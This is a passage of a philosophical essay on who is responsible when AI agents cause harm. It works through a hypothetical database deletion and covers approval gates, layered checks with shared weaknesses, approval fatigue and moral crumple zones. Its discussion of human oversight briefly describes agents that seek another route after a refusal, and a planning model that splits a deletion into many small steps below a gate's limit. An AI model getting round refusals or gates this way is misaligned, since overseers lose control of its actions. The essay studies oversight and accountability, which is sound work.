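Customers are entitled to an answer even if the company cannot explain the agent's behaviour. Baum and colleagues hold that a student whom the secretary agent turned away is still owed an answer if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed her request. The research leader can explain what she told the agent to do and why. Customers may also be owed an answer when they already know the facts. Kiener thinks the child's family may demand to hear from the lorry driver himself that he took care, even if they already know he did. If Kiener is right, publishing the gate's log would not fulfil the company's duty to answer.

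Applying Baum and colleagues' account to a company, rather than to one person in charge, assumes that an organisation can have reasons and explain them. Rubel and colleagues find this plausible. If they are wrong, the company's managers and staff would presumably have the duty to answer instead.

### Is an answer enough?

Kiener suggests that a fair practice of answering might leave no need for blame. He points out that a responsibility gap exists only when someone needs to be responsible and nobody is. The movements of the planets leave no gap, because nobody needs to be responsible for them. So anyone who thinks AI creates gaps in blame has to explain why we need blame as well as answers. Kiener allows that blame may still be appropriate if someone's answer reveals a fault.

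An answer would only partly satisfy Sparrow. It might give the relatives of the dead the explanation he thought they deserved, but he also wanted someone to put on trial. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) mentions John Danaher's related worry that scapegoating and even vigilantism will increase as companies take advantage of responsibility gaps. People who want to see someone punished may not accept a polite explanation from a careful company. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), philosophers have not reached a consensus that answerability solves the problem.

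An answer is not enough if someone was at fault, but it is how the customers find out whom to blame. If nobody was, a theory on which someone is still to blame would be unfair to that person. The customers may still need compensation, which Baum and colleagues treat as a separate question. Kiener's case is weaker when he claims that answering encourages people to take care, because it will do so only if somebody checks the answers and can act on a bad one.

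### The five versions of the accident

Baum and colleagues use their classification of failures to determine who must answer for an accident and who may be to blame. Someone who wrote sound rules and inspected the results conscientiously must answer for the accident but is not to blame. Anyone negligent in either task may be to blame. If the mechanism failed to apply sound rules, its provider must answer. More than one party may have to answer for the same accident.

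The table applies these distinctions to the database. The company must answer in every version, because it ran both the agent and the old clean-up job on records it had a duty to protect.

| What happened | Who else must answer | Who may be to blame | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule covered the storage service | The rule author | Whoever left the default at "allow" without considering it | A clean-up that destroys live records was a foreseeable kind of harm, and blocking unlisted services was an easy precaution |
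| The gate failed to apply its rule | The gate maker | The gate maker, if ordinary testing would have found the bug; the company, if it never tried the rule out | The rule was sound, so any fault was in making or checking the gate |
| The engineer approved | The engineer, and whoever designed the approval step | The engineer, if she had the time and information to refuse; otherwise, whoever put her in that position | A chance to refuse counts only if she could make proper use of it |
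| The manager had switched the gate off | The manager | The manager, and any superior who knew and did nothing | He removed a precaution against a known danger and put nothing in its place |
| The gate blocked the step that would have saved the data | The rule author, and whoever maintained the old job | Whoever neglected the job; the rule author, only if the need for an emergency exception was foreseeable | The rule was reasonable, and the job destroyed the records, not the agent |

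These verdicts assume nothing else went wrong. If the company kept no backups of its customers' records, it may be to blame in all five versions.

The gate maker in the second version is a difficult case for Kiener's theory, because a gate that lets a command through does not delete anything. Kiener sets aside the general problem of whether people cause what they fail to prevent. But his list of contributors to a self-driving car crash includes people whose safety measures failed to compensate for other errors, so he would presumably include the gate maker too.

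The manager's case is more complicated if the gate he switched off had the same bug. Kiener discusses a car that speeds up because of a fault in its owner's settings. If the settings had been fine, a malfunction in the engineer's backup safety system would have made it speed up anyway. He holds that only the owner is answerable, because the backup never took effect. By the same reasoning, the manager must answer for the lost records and the gate maker need not. If he had left the gate on, the gate maker would have had to answer for them. It may still be to blame for selling a defective gate.

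### Whose luck matters

The gate maker in that example was lucky. Philosophers call it *moral luck* when what we hold people responsible for depends on things outside their control. Suppose two rule authors are equally thoughtless and both leave the default at "allow". One author's agent happens to change a storage period, and the other's never does. On Michael Zimmerman's view of such cases, which Porter adopts, the unlucky author is no more to blame than the other, but she is to blame for more things.

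Without a gate, the deployer depends on the agent happening to act well on a given night. Baum and colleagues suggest that once a gate is installed, the luck that matters is whether the rules, written beforehand, happen to cover what comes up. Two careful people may write different rules because one of them once worked with a storage service and remembers what it can do.

Baum and colleagues hold that she owes an answer however things turn out, so an accident that her rules did not cover need not count as proof that the rules were inadequate. Whether she has a justification or an excuse depends on what she could reasonably have anticipated. That is right in principle, but a missing rule looks obvious once everyone knows what it would have prevented. The customers could ask someone who has not heard about the accident to review the rules, and see whether that person notices the storage service.

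Baum and colleagues also think that anyone who takes on a role accepts some of the luck that comes with it. This seems fair to a rule author who had the time to write the rules properly and the authority to change them. It seems less fair to an engineer who had no say in how the gate worked and happened to be on call when it referred the clean-up command to her. A colleague who was off that night might have approved the same command.

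## Does each added check leave the others with less responsibility?

Other people besides the engineer on call could have saved the records. Someone wrote the rule that referred the command to her, someone built the gate, and someone decided what she would see on her screen. Each of them can say that they played only a small part and that somebody else should have caught the mistake.

The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions, so it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. Thompson rejected the two usual responses. Blaming the person at the top often means blaming someone who knew nothing about the decision, and blaming the whole organisation treats the clerk who objected like the official who gave the order. He preferred to ask what each official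 had caused, whether they had acted knowingly and freely, and whether their excuses were valid.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s and added three more barriers to accountability. Developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies own software while disclaiming liability for what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that she was concerned with who should answer for harm as well as who pays for it.

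A gate can raise all four barriers. It adds a gate maker, a rule author and an approver to the people involved, has bugs of its own, and gives people a new way to blame the computer by saying "the gate allowed it". Contracts can make matters worse. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examines terms of service that treat whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intent. The user owns the output and is responsible for it, however much the agent did by itself. Nissenbaum complained of ownership without liability. Under these terms the user has both, but has much less control over how the agent works than the company that built it.

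Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues define the problem more strictly. It arises when it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome but not to hold any of its members responsible:

$$R(G,h) \land \neg\exists i \in G:\ R(i,h)$$

Here $G$ is the group, $h$ is the harm, and $R(x,h)$ means that it is reasonable to hold $x$ responsible for $h$. As in the chewing gum example, it is not enough that the responsible person is hard to find.

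Many cases that look like this problem may not meet the definition. *Accountability for large language models in health care* describes a hypothetical patient who follows a chatbot's advice and is harmed by a late diagnosis. The clinician did not write the advice, the health authority had approved the chatbot for a less risky purpose, and the vendor disclaims clinical liability. Each has a plausible defence, but it may still be a bad one. The authority could perhaps have found out how clinics were using the chatbot, and the disclaimer does not show that the vendor was careful.

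### Three checks on one command

Suppose the company reacts to the accident by adding checks. A clean-up command now has to pass a fixed rule, a classifier and an engineer, any of which can stop it. Each misses 10% of harmful commands. If their misses are independent, so that a command that gets past the rule is no more likely than any other to get past the classifier or the engineer, the share that gets past all of them is

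$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or one harmful command in 1,000.

But checks often have a weakness in common. Suppose that 5% of harmful commands would empty live tables with names like "test_old", and that the rule, the classifier and the engineer all go by the name. They all miss every one of these commands. If each still misses 10% overall, it must miss about 5.3% of the rest. Even if those other misses are independent, the share that gets through is now

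$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.050$$

That is about 50 commands in 1,000 instead of one, although each check is as good as before when tested alone. The engineer also contributes much less than she seems to. Removing her would raise the number of harmful commands that get through from 1 to 10 if the checks' misses were independent, but only from about 50 to about 53 with the shared weakness.

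A check can also hide a fault somewhere else. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. An earlier model had used both software and hardware interlocks to protect patients, but the Therac-25 relied on software for that protection. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, reported that the earlier model's software contained one of the same errors. The interlocks had kept that error from hurting anyone, so there had been little reason to look for it.

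### Leaving it to the others

Checking carefully takes time. Suppose a careful check misses 10% of harmful commands, a hasty one misses 50%, and the misses are again independent.

| Careful checks, out of three | Harmful commands that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Three | 1 |
| Two | 5 |
| One | 25 |
| None | 125 |

An engineer who trusts the rule and the classifier can work out that being hasty will let through only four more of every 1,000 harmful commands. She has other work to do, so this may seem acceptable. But the rule author and the classifier's makers can reason in the same way. If they are all hasty, 125 commands get through, more than the 100 that would get past a single careful check on its own.

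The engineer's calculation assumes that the others are careful. If her argument is good, it is equally good for them, and once they act on it, the assumption is false. If she had known they were hasty, she would have seen that her own care could stop another 100 commands in 1,000. So the danger is greatest when nobody knows how the other checks work.

People who build one check may still rely on another. A rule author who has seen the classifier's test results for deletions can reasonably spend her time on something the classifier handles badly. But she needs evidence that the classifier catches the commands her rule misses, not just that it checks them.

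### What a failed check causes

Each person's contribution may seem to shrink as more people become involved. Goetze argues that causal responsibility for an autonomous system's actions is so diluted across teams that assigning it to particular people may be hard to justify. An article on AIhub makes a similar point about "distributed causation", in which no single actor controlled every link in the chain.

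When checks run in series, though, nobody needs to control all of them to prevent harm. The records would have survived if the rule or the classifier had blocked the command, or if the engineer had refused it, so the loss required all three failures.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, a system for investigating accidents that involve several AI agents, robots or people, use a measure that captures this. They take it from work by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern on degrees of responsibility:

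$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}$$

$X$ is a set of acts and omissions, including at least one by the party in question, that would have prevented the harm if they had all been different. It must contain nothing unnecessary. $W$ is the set of other events that we have to hold fixed for that change to prevent the harm. If several sets qualify, the party gets the highest resulting value.

For each of the three checks, $X$ contains a single failure and $W$ is empty, so $\rho = 1$ for the rule author, the classifier's makers and the engineer. If the company had added a fourth check and it had failed too, whoever ran it would also have had a degree of 1, and nobody else's degree would have fallen.

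The result changes if the checks vote. Suppose the company blocks a command only if at least two of the three checks object. If none objects, no single objection would have saved the records, so $X$ must contain two failures and each party's degree is $1/2$. More generally, if it takes $m$ objections to stop a command and nobody objects, each degree is $1/m$. On this measure, a party's causal responsibility is diluted when it would have needed others' help to stop the harm, not merely because others could have stopped it too.

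This measure works only if failing to prevent a harm can be a way of causing it, which some philosophers deny. It may also count too many causes, since the night porter could have saved the records by pulling out a plug. Du and Chen avoid this by counting a failure to intervene only if someone had a duty to intervene. We therefore have to decide who should have acted before we can calculate who contributed. But requiring a duty also makes the dispute about omissions less important here. Even someone who denies that omissions are causes can accept that the engineer had a duty to examine the command, and that the records would have survived if she had examined it properly and refused it.

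A degree of 1 is not a finding of fault. The rule author could have a degree of 1 after taking every reasonable precaution.

### Shares of responsibility

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility by tracing how much each party contributed to a failure and then computing each party's share using agreed weights. In its example of an agent that navigates websites, the user's part is negligible unless the user authorised the action or was told of the risk.

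Shares are necessary when deciding who pays compensation. If the customers lost £90,000, they should receive £90,000 in total, so the gate maker need not pay any amount that the engineer's employer has already paid.

Dividing blame into shares gives strange results. Suppose the company that deployed the AI and a careless rule author are each half responsible for an accident. If the company had also installed a classifier and asked an engineer to approve the command, and both had failed, an equal division would leave the rule author with a quarter. Yet she would have written the same rule just as carelessly. The company could reduce her share to almost nothing by adding dozens of useless checks.

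More plausibly, several people can each be responsible for the whole harm. If two thieves steal a piano that neither could lift alone, each is responsible for stealing the whole piano. This fits Kiener's view that AI leaves an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap. Du and Chen likewise warn that their degrees of responsibility are not shares and need not add up to one. With the three checks in a row, the degrees of the people behind them add up to three.

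People can each be responsible for the whole harm without being equally to blame. A rule author who had a week to think about the default is more at fault than an engineer who had ten seconds to read a command. People may blame one party less because there is another to blame, but that does not make the first party's conduct any better.

An added check can still justifiably reduce someone's blame, because it can lower the risk she takes. Suppose the rule author knows that her rule misses some harmful commands. All of those commands will run if nothing else checks them, but only about one in 100 will get past two careful and independent checks. Leaving the gap while she works on something more urgent may then be reasonable. But if the other checks rely on the same misleading table names as her rule, they will miss the same commands that those names cause her rule to miss. Relying on those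 checks then makes no one safer, and if she should have known this, she has no better excuse than she had without them.

### Responsibility for the whole arrangement

Suppose the rule author, the classifier's makers and the engineer all did their jobs well, and each check met its target of missing no more than 10% of harmful commands. But it was nobody's job to ask whether the checks shared a weakness, and a command to empty "test_old" passed all three.

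This may be a real problem of many hands in van de Poel's sense. The company could have foreseen that live tables might have misleading names and could have tested the checks together, but no individual seems to have neglected a duty.

Companies act only through people, so when nobody was assigned the job, the person who designed the approval process is often to blame. But the process may have grown over several years, as one manager bought the gate, her successor added the classifier, and a third asked engineers to approve whatever was left. Each made a sensible addition to what was already there, and only the company was in a position to review the whole arrangement throughout that time.

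Holding the company responsible makes sense in such a case because it owes its customers care and can apologise, compensate them and change its procedures. But Thompson's warning still applies, and blaming the organisation should not excuse a manager who knew about the shared weakness and kept quiet.

Organisations also affect whether anyone has to face the people harmed. *Find the Gap* argues that the people within an autonomous system, which includes staff as well as machines, rarely have roles that make them answerable to those the system may hurt. The person who writes the database gate's rules may never speak to a customer, so she can do her job conscientiously for years without learning how a lost record affects anyone.

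Companies often respond by naming an accountable person. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes an article, based on a panel of experts convened by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, that recommends naming a human accountable for every decision. The article also recommends governing the whole system, including the developers and the company that deploys the agent, so that responsibility remains shared. SmarterArticles points out that naming someone is much easier than governing the whole system well. The named person can address a weakness shared by the checks only if she has the authority to change all of them. If she doesn't, the company may only have chosen in advance whom to blame.

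The same problem is harder when the parts come from different firms. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop in Valencia where 30 experts discussed the risks of AI agents. An agent may combine one firm's model with another's plug-ins and a third's data service. Many of these firms already have legal duties, but the duties are attached to particular roles and sectors and do not neatly cover the agent's work from beginning to end. Jenkins and colleagues want clearer models of who controls each part and when a duty to monitor or intervene passes from one party to another.

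*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* recommends distributing responsibility across the layers of delegation. This is good advice if it means giving those responsible for each layer their own duties, including a duty to look at how the layers work together, but not if it lets them take less care because there are more layers.

A conceptual framework published in the journal *Digital Society* in 2026 is more pessimistic. SmarterArticles describes it as a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost across the steps of an agent's workflow. For example, one model might draft a plan, another retrieve the data and a tool carry out the change, with a person involved near the beginning or the end.

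This is a believable description of how people come to feel less responsible. But, as with the sabotaged car, another step between a person and a harm reduces her responsibility only if it leaves her less able to foresee or prevent that kind of harm. Suppose a planning model splits one large deletion into 500 small ones, each below the gate's limit. The rule author has an excuse if she had no way of knowing that the model did this, but the extra step doesn't excuse her if she had seen it happen in a trial the week before.

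### Moral entanglement

Goetze argues that developers must take responsibility even when they are not to blame. He compares them to the parents of a child who angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner. The parents did not do it, but we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as someone at the next table might, we would think they had failed to understand something about being parents.

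He explains this with the idea of *moral entanglement*. People are morally entangled with something that acts on its own when it is unclear where their agency ends and its behaviour begins. The child acted independently, but years of the parents' choices helped shape what the child did.

Developers are entangled with their systems because they decide how the systems respond to the situations they encounter. This holds even for a learned classifier, since people chose its training data and judged when training was complete. Their profession gives them a further reason to take responsibility, because they are usually best placed to anticipate harm and correct its causes. After an accident, they should help the victims understand what happened, try to make amends and change the system.

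In the problem of many hands, unclear boundaries between people's contributions make it hard to blame any of them. Goetze argues that these unclear boundaries also create the entanglement. Adding an engineer to the team does not release her colleagues from their obligations.

The account is less convincing about how much each person owes. Goetze thinks entanglement comes in degrees, with strong ties creating obligations and weak ones creating only reasons that other considerations can outweigh. A tie is stronger the more it matters to the person's identity, which is why a parent owes more for a child's conduct than a citizen owes for the state's. But suppose two people wrote the gate's rules together, one a proud professional and the other a contractor for whom it was just a job. It would be odd if the contractor owed the customers less because she cared less. Her control over the rules and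 what she agreed to do seem like better guides to how much she owes.

### What signed records can settle

The people involved may disagree about what happened before they disagree about who is to blame. Du and Chen designed Audita for such disputes. Every participant, human or machine, signs each message it sends. The message lists the earlier messages it responds to and its intended effect. Audita seals these messages into a record that nobody can alter unnoticed.

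After an accident, Du and Chen's system, Audita, sets aside any command whose effects never reached the harm. It calculates degrees of responsibility for the rest, then reruns the events without each supposed cause to see whether the harm becomes less likely. This could be a large improvement on ordinary logs. Du and Chen cite a benchmark in which the best methods for reading such logs identified the agent at fault 53.5% of the time and the faulty step only 14.2% of the time. On simulated robot incidents, Audita assigned no blame for genuine accidents, while the AI judges used for comparison always named someone.

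Audita also separates involvement from culpability. Suppose a malicious employee programs an agent to destroy a table only if the engineer sends her usual end-of-shift message. The records would have survived if she had sent nothing, so her degree of responsibility is 1. She would not be culpable under Audita, because culpability also requires breaching a registered duty. Du and Chen prove that nobody can frame a rule-following participant in this way, assuming, among other things, that nobody steals the signing keys.

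They also assume that people and machines influence one another only through recorded messages. If a manager stops at the engineer's desk and tells her to approve everything before the weekend, the record will contain her approval but not his instruction. Jenkins and colleagues observe that, in practice, a different firm may hold the logs a supervisor needs, and that detailed logs can expose private information. A complete record of what the database agent deleted, for example, would be another copy of the customers' data that somebody would have to protect.

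*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* suggests making responsibility part of the normal workflow by recording separately who started an action, approved the plan, made the change and deployed it. This record would make it easier to ask each person the right question. It would also help counter the assumption that someone else's check will catch a failure, because the rule author could see that the engineer approves most commands within two seconds.

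But a record can show that someone breached a duty only if somebody has stated the duty. In the version of the accident where no rule covered the storage service, everyone may have followed every registered rule. Audita could trace the loss to the command that shortened the storage period and find nobody culpable. Du and Chen intend their findings as an input to human and legal judgement, and in this case people would still have to decide most of the question of responsibility themselves. An investigator would have to ask the rule author how she chose the gate's default.

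## Can the person who approves an agent's actions fairly be blamed?

In the third version of the database accident, the gate referred the clean-up command to the engineer on call, and she approved it. The log records her name and the time. If the customers want someone to blame, she is the easiest person to find, and everyone else involved has a reason to say she was at fault.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for people in her position, who absorb the blame when a system fails although they had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

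### Three Mile Island and Flight 447

In March 1979, part of a nuclear reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe had accidentally cut off a flow of water, and the reactor shut itself down as planned. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the core, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, which had started automatically.

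Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes. But the plant's managers had ignored trouble with the filters and skimped on valve tests to save money, and the designers had built a control room that hid the state of the reactor. An engineer whose screen shows "empty table test_old", when the table holds this year's orders, is in much the same position as those operators.

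Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

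In May 2026, a Paris appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter and found them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both in 2023. The trade publication Airways reports that the appeal judges thought the companies should have dealt sooner with the icing and with inadequate pilot training. The ruling is not final, since Airbus (2026) has announced an appeal to France's Court of Cassation. "Solely" would overstate the companies' moral responsibility, because even Elish thinks the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover.

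Elish explains how certification helped put the pilots in this position. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does and the plane still crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. A gate maker can likewise argue that its gate worked perfectly because it referred the dangerous command to a person.

This is why Elish thinks a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat. Nobody has to plan it, because the structure of the system directs blame to the nearest operator. She does not expect it in every accident. In the Therac-25 overdoses, for example, the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to trace the fault before the public heard about it. The risk is greater when an accident is immediately famous and the operator had a visible chance to prevent it,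 as a person with an approval button does.

But blaming an operator is sometimes fair. Elish's concept is a warning that an operator's blame may exceed their control, but it doesn't specify how much control would make the blame fair.

### What an approver needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a more exact test in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this effectively only if she meets four conditions.

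*Causal power* means that she can make a relevant difference. A disconnected stop button gives her none. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that some agents look for another route after a refusal, so an approver may also have less power than she seems to. If the engineer refuses to empty the table and the agent then removes the same records one by one, her refusal has achieved little.

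*Epistemic access* means that the approver knows enough about the situation, including which risk is present and what would reduce it. Approval requests often don't provide this knowledge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that the requests show commands instead of the commands' effects on files. A short command to run a script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Even a complete description of the command may not be enough because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, deleting an old backup is harmless unless the agent has already emptied the original.

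*Self-control* means that the approver can choose any of the available actions and carry out that choice. Someone who has not slept may lack it, and so may someone whose job is too dull for any normal person to keep paying attention.

*Fitting intentions* means that the approver wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. An engineer whose bonus depends on finishing the clean-up by Friday has a reason to approve it that is unrelated to safety.

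Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, which gives them a short formula:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \text{moral responsibility} + \text{fitting intentions}$$

If someone bribes the engineer to approve a deletion, she is responsible but ineffective. If she means well but cannot tell what the command will do, she is neither effective nor responsible. She can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and she must meet each one well enough for the task. Several people, such as the engineer and the deployer, can meet the conditions at once.

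Sterz and colleagues define the second condition as having sufficient knowledge. Taken literally, this would excuse an engineer who had all the facts on her screen and never looked at them. The weaker reading avoids this, because she meets the condition if she could have found out the facts with an effort we can fairly expect of her. It also makes the time she had very important.

### More requests than anyone can understand

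In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) consider software companies where agents write changes and a person approves each one. They argue that approvers run out of time as companies use more agents. Someone has *authority* over a decision if the organisation recognises her as the person who makes it, whether or not she understands it. She has *capacity* if, in the time available, she can understand what the decision involves and how it might go wrong, well enough to justify making her responsible for it.

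A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision takes effect and nobody has both. If $O(D)$ means that decision $D$ took effect, and $A(E,D)$ and $C(E,D)$ mean that $E$ had authority over it and capacity for it, then

$$\text{vacuum}(D) \iff O(D) \land \neg\exists E:\ \big(A(E,D) \land C(E,D)\big)$$

Let $G$ be the rate at which requests arrive and $H$ the rate at which a person can understand them. If $G$ is no greater than $H$, she can review each request properly. As $G$ rises above $H$, she has less time for each. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once $G/H$ passes some threshold $\tau$, her review stops affecting the decision at all. They use the term "ritual review" for this situation, where she still signs off on requests but no longer understands them.

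Suppose the engineer receives 300 requests in an eight-hour day, which leaves 96 seconds for each. If it takes four minutes to understand one, she can review only 120 properly, so $G/H = 300/120 = 2.5$. Whether she has passed the threshold $\tau$ depends on how short a review can be and still be useful. She has passed it if a review becomes useless below two minutes ($\tau = 2$), but not if 80 seconds would still catch most problems ($\tau = 3$).

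Romanchuk and Bondar report no data and say they don't need to know the value of $\tau$, because for any fixed $H$ there is some $G$ large enough to exceed it. This is true, but it shows only that a vacuum would appear at some workload, not that any real company has reached that workload. They also assume that review collapses suddenly at the threshold, although attention might decline gradually.

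The argument also depends on an openly stated assumption that the organisation favours speed over careful review. Otherwise the engineer could study 120 requests and leave the other 180 waiting. The company would lose time, but nobody would have approved anything without understanding it.

### Can a gate reduce the load?

Many companies respond to failures by adding automated checks. Romanchuk and Bondar claim that this makes the vacuum worse. If each request arrives with a row of green ticks, a hurried reviewer will look at the ticks instead of reading the code, because it is faster. Over months, reviewers stop routinely reading the code and get worse at it, so $H$ falls while the number of requests stays the same.

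This is plausible for checks that add information to a request and leave the decision to her, but it doesn't follow for checks that decide requests without her. Suppose a gate decides 270 of the 300 requests and refers the other 30. The engineer now has 16 minutes for each. The remaining requests are probably harder, but even if each takes 12 minutes to understand, she can review 40 a day, and $G/H$ falls from 2.5 to 0.75.

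Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype built by Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, that sent each action to a small AI model. The model approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate. The safest gate in the simulation sent the reviewer only some of the actions.

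Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that the relief won't last. They hold that better tools move the threshold without removing it, and a company that runs ten times as many agents will again send the engineer 300 requests. They are right, but the company chooses how many agents to run. They could also ask who understood the 270 decisions that the gate made alone. Nobody examined those one by one, but the rule's author had the authority to permit that kind of action and perhaps a whole afternoon to think about it. That may well be a better basis for responsibility than the engineer's 96 seconds per request.

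### What people do with approval requests

The best figures on real approvals come from Anthropic, which can observe how people use Claude Code. It first reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and in August 2026 it gave the figure as 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If three requests in every hundred are bad, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably safe and routine. The planted commands are better evidence, because all of them were dangerous. The paid testers refused about 17% of these early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

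The decline fits *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention because they approve so much, although the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest. But a lighter workload alone would not have solved the problem, because about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few requests.

People also stop answering requests altogether. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports of agents harming files, and in 80 of those 105 the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. The reports cover only accidents, so they do not show how often the same choice ended well.

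Turning off approval requests does not always mean giving up oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that overseers need to be able to intervene when it matters, but do not have to approve every action. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Each explanation is probably true of some people. Interrupting also works only if the overseer can act before the harm is done, and an agent can delete everything in a database table in less than a second.

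*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is to step in. Much of the paper's evidence concerns AI use in general, such as writing essays with a chatbot, so it supports the claim about approvers only indirectly. But an engineer who hasn't written a clean-up job for two years will probably be slower to notice a bad one.

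### Accepting the role

An approver who could not have understood a particular request may still be to blame for agreeing to approve requests that she knew she would not understand. Her fault, like a drunk driver's, would lie in an earlier decision.

An approver's responsibility depends partly on what she knew when she took the job. If the company told her to expect a few requests a night and she got 300, she wasn't wrong to accept it. What matters then is how she responded once she learned the real number. If she told her manager that she could no longer read the requests, she did most of what we can expect of an employee. If she said nothing for a year because the on-call pay was good, she shares the blame for the failures that got through.

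She could also have refused every request she didn't understand. This option deserves more attention than it usually gets, since refusing normally leaves the records as they are. But if she would have lost her job for refusing, she has at least a partial excuse. The excuse weakens as the stakes rise, so it is better when the risk is to some test entries than when it is to a hospital's drug records.

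A programmer who runs his own agents is in a different position. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such users both want the work done and are supposed to supervise it. This dual role makes oversight harder, but it gives the programmer control over $G$. If he starts ten agents before lunch and approves whatever they ask, he has created the flood of requests himself.

### Designing the role

Someone other than the engineer on call chose the number of requests, and that person could have worked out that 300 requests at four minutes each take 20 hours. Even if nobody could have understood the command that emptied the table, someone could have understood the arrangement that made this likely, and had the authority to change it. Romanchuk and Bondar's vacuum concerns single decisions and doesn't extend to the decision to run the process this way.

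The designer of the role may have an excuse too. A manager who set up approvals in 2024 might reasonably have believed that professionals read what they approve. That belief has been much harder to defend since Anthropic and others published their results.

Mitchell and colleagues complain that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, and they list what developers and deployers should do about it. Developers can have the reviewer write down her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation influences her less. Deployers can enforce breaks, rotate the work, choose approvers who know the subject, and make sure approvers don't benefit from saying yes. Sterz and colleagues warn that if a reviewer has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may let a bad result through to avoid having to explain herself.

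Deployers can also plant known errors, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and see whether the approver catches them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and suggest that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. A company that kept the results to use against the engineer after an accident would be strengthening the crumple zone. A company also can't claim to have relied on the engineer's approval if its tests showed that she missed most of the planted errors.

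These points imply that the engineer's blame depends on her circumstances. Suppose the clean-up command was the 241st request of her day, and the screen showed only the name "test_old". She could approve or block the command, but she lacked the information and time to decide well, so most of the blame belongs to whoever arranged her work. Suppose instead that it was the second request of a quiet shift, that the screen showed the table had received 4,000 new orders that week, and that she approved the command while reading something else. Then she is to blame, and it would be a mistake to call her a moral crumple zone.

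### Kinds of human involvement

Companies often say that a human is in the loop without saying what she can do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three set-ups by how her answers affect the result. The paper borrows the idea from the theory of computation, where a running program may consult an outside source called an oracle. Here the person is the oracle. The paper's own example is a route planner, and the database examples are invented.

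| Set-up | What the person can do | Route planner | Database agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the machine finish or stop it | Accept or reject one route | Approve or stop one finished clean-up plan |
| Endpoint action | Make one real choice at the end | Choose among several routes | Choose which of three clean-up plans to run |
| Involved interaction | Make repeated choices that change what the machine does next | Discuss stops, timing and type of road | Decide with the agent which records count as old |

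An engineer who can only approve or stop a finished plan is a trivial monitor under this scheme, because she contributes nothing else to the plan. She is still in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, because nothing happens without her approval.

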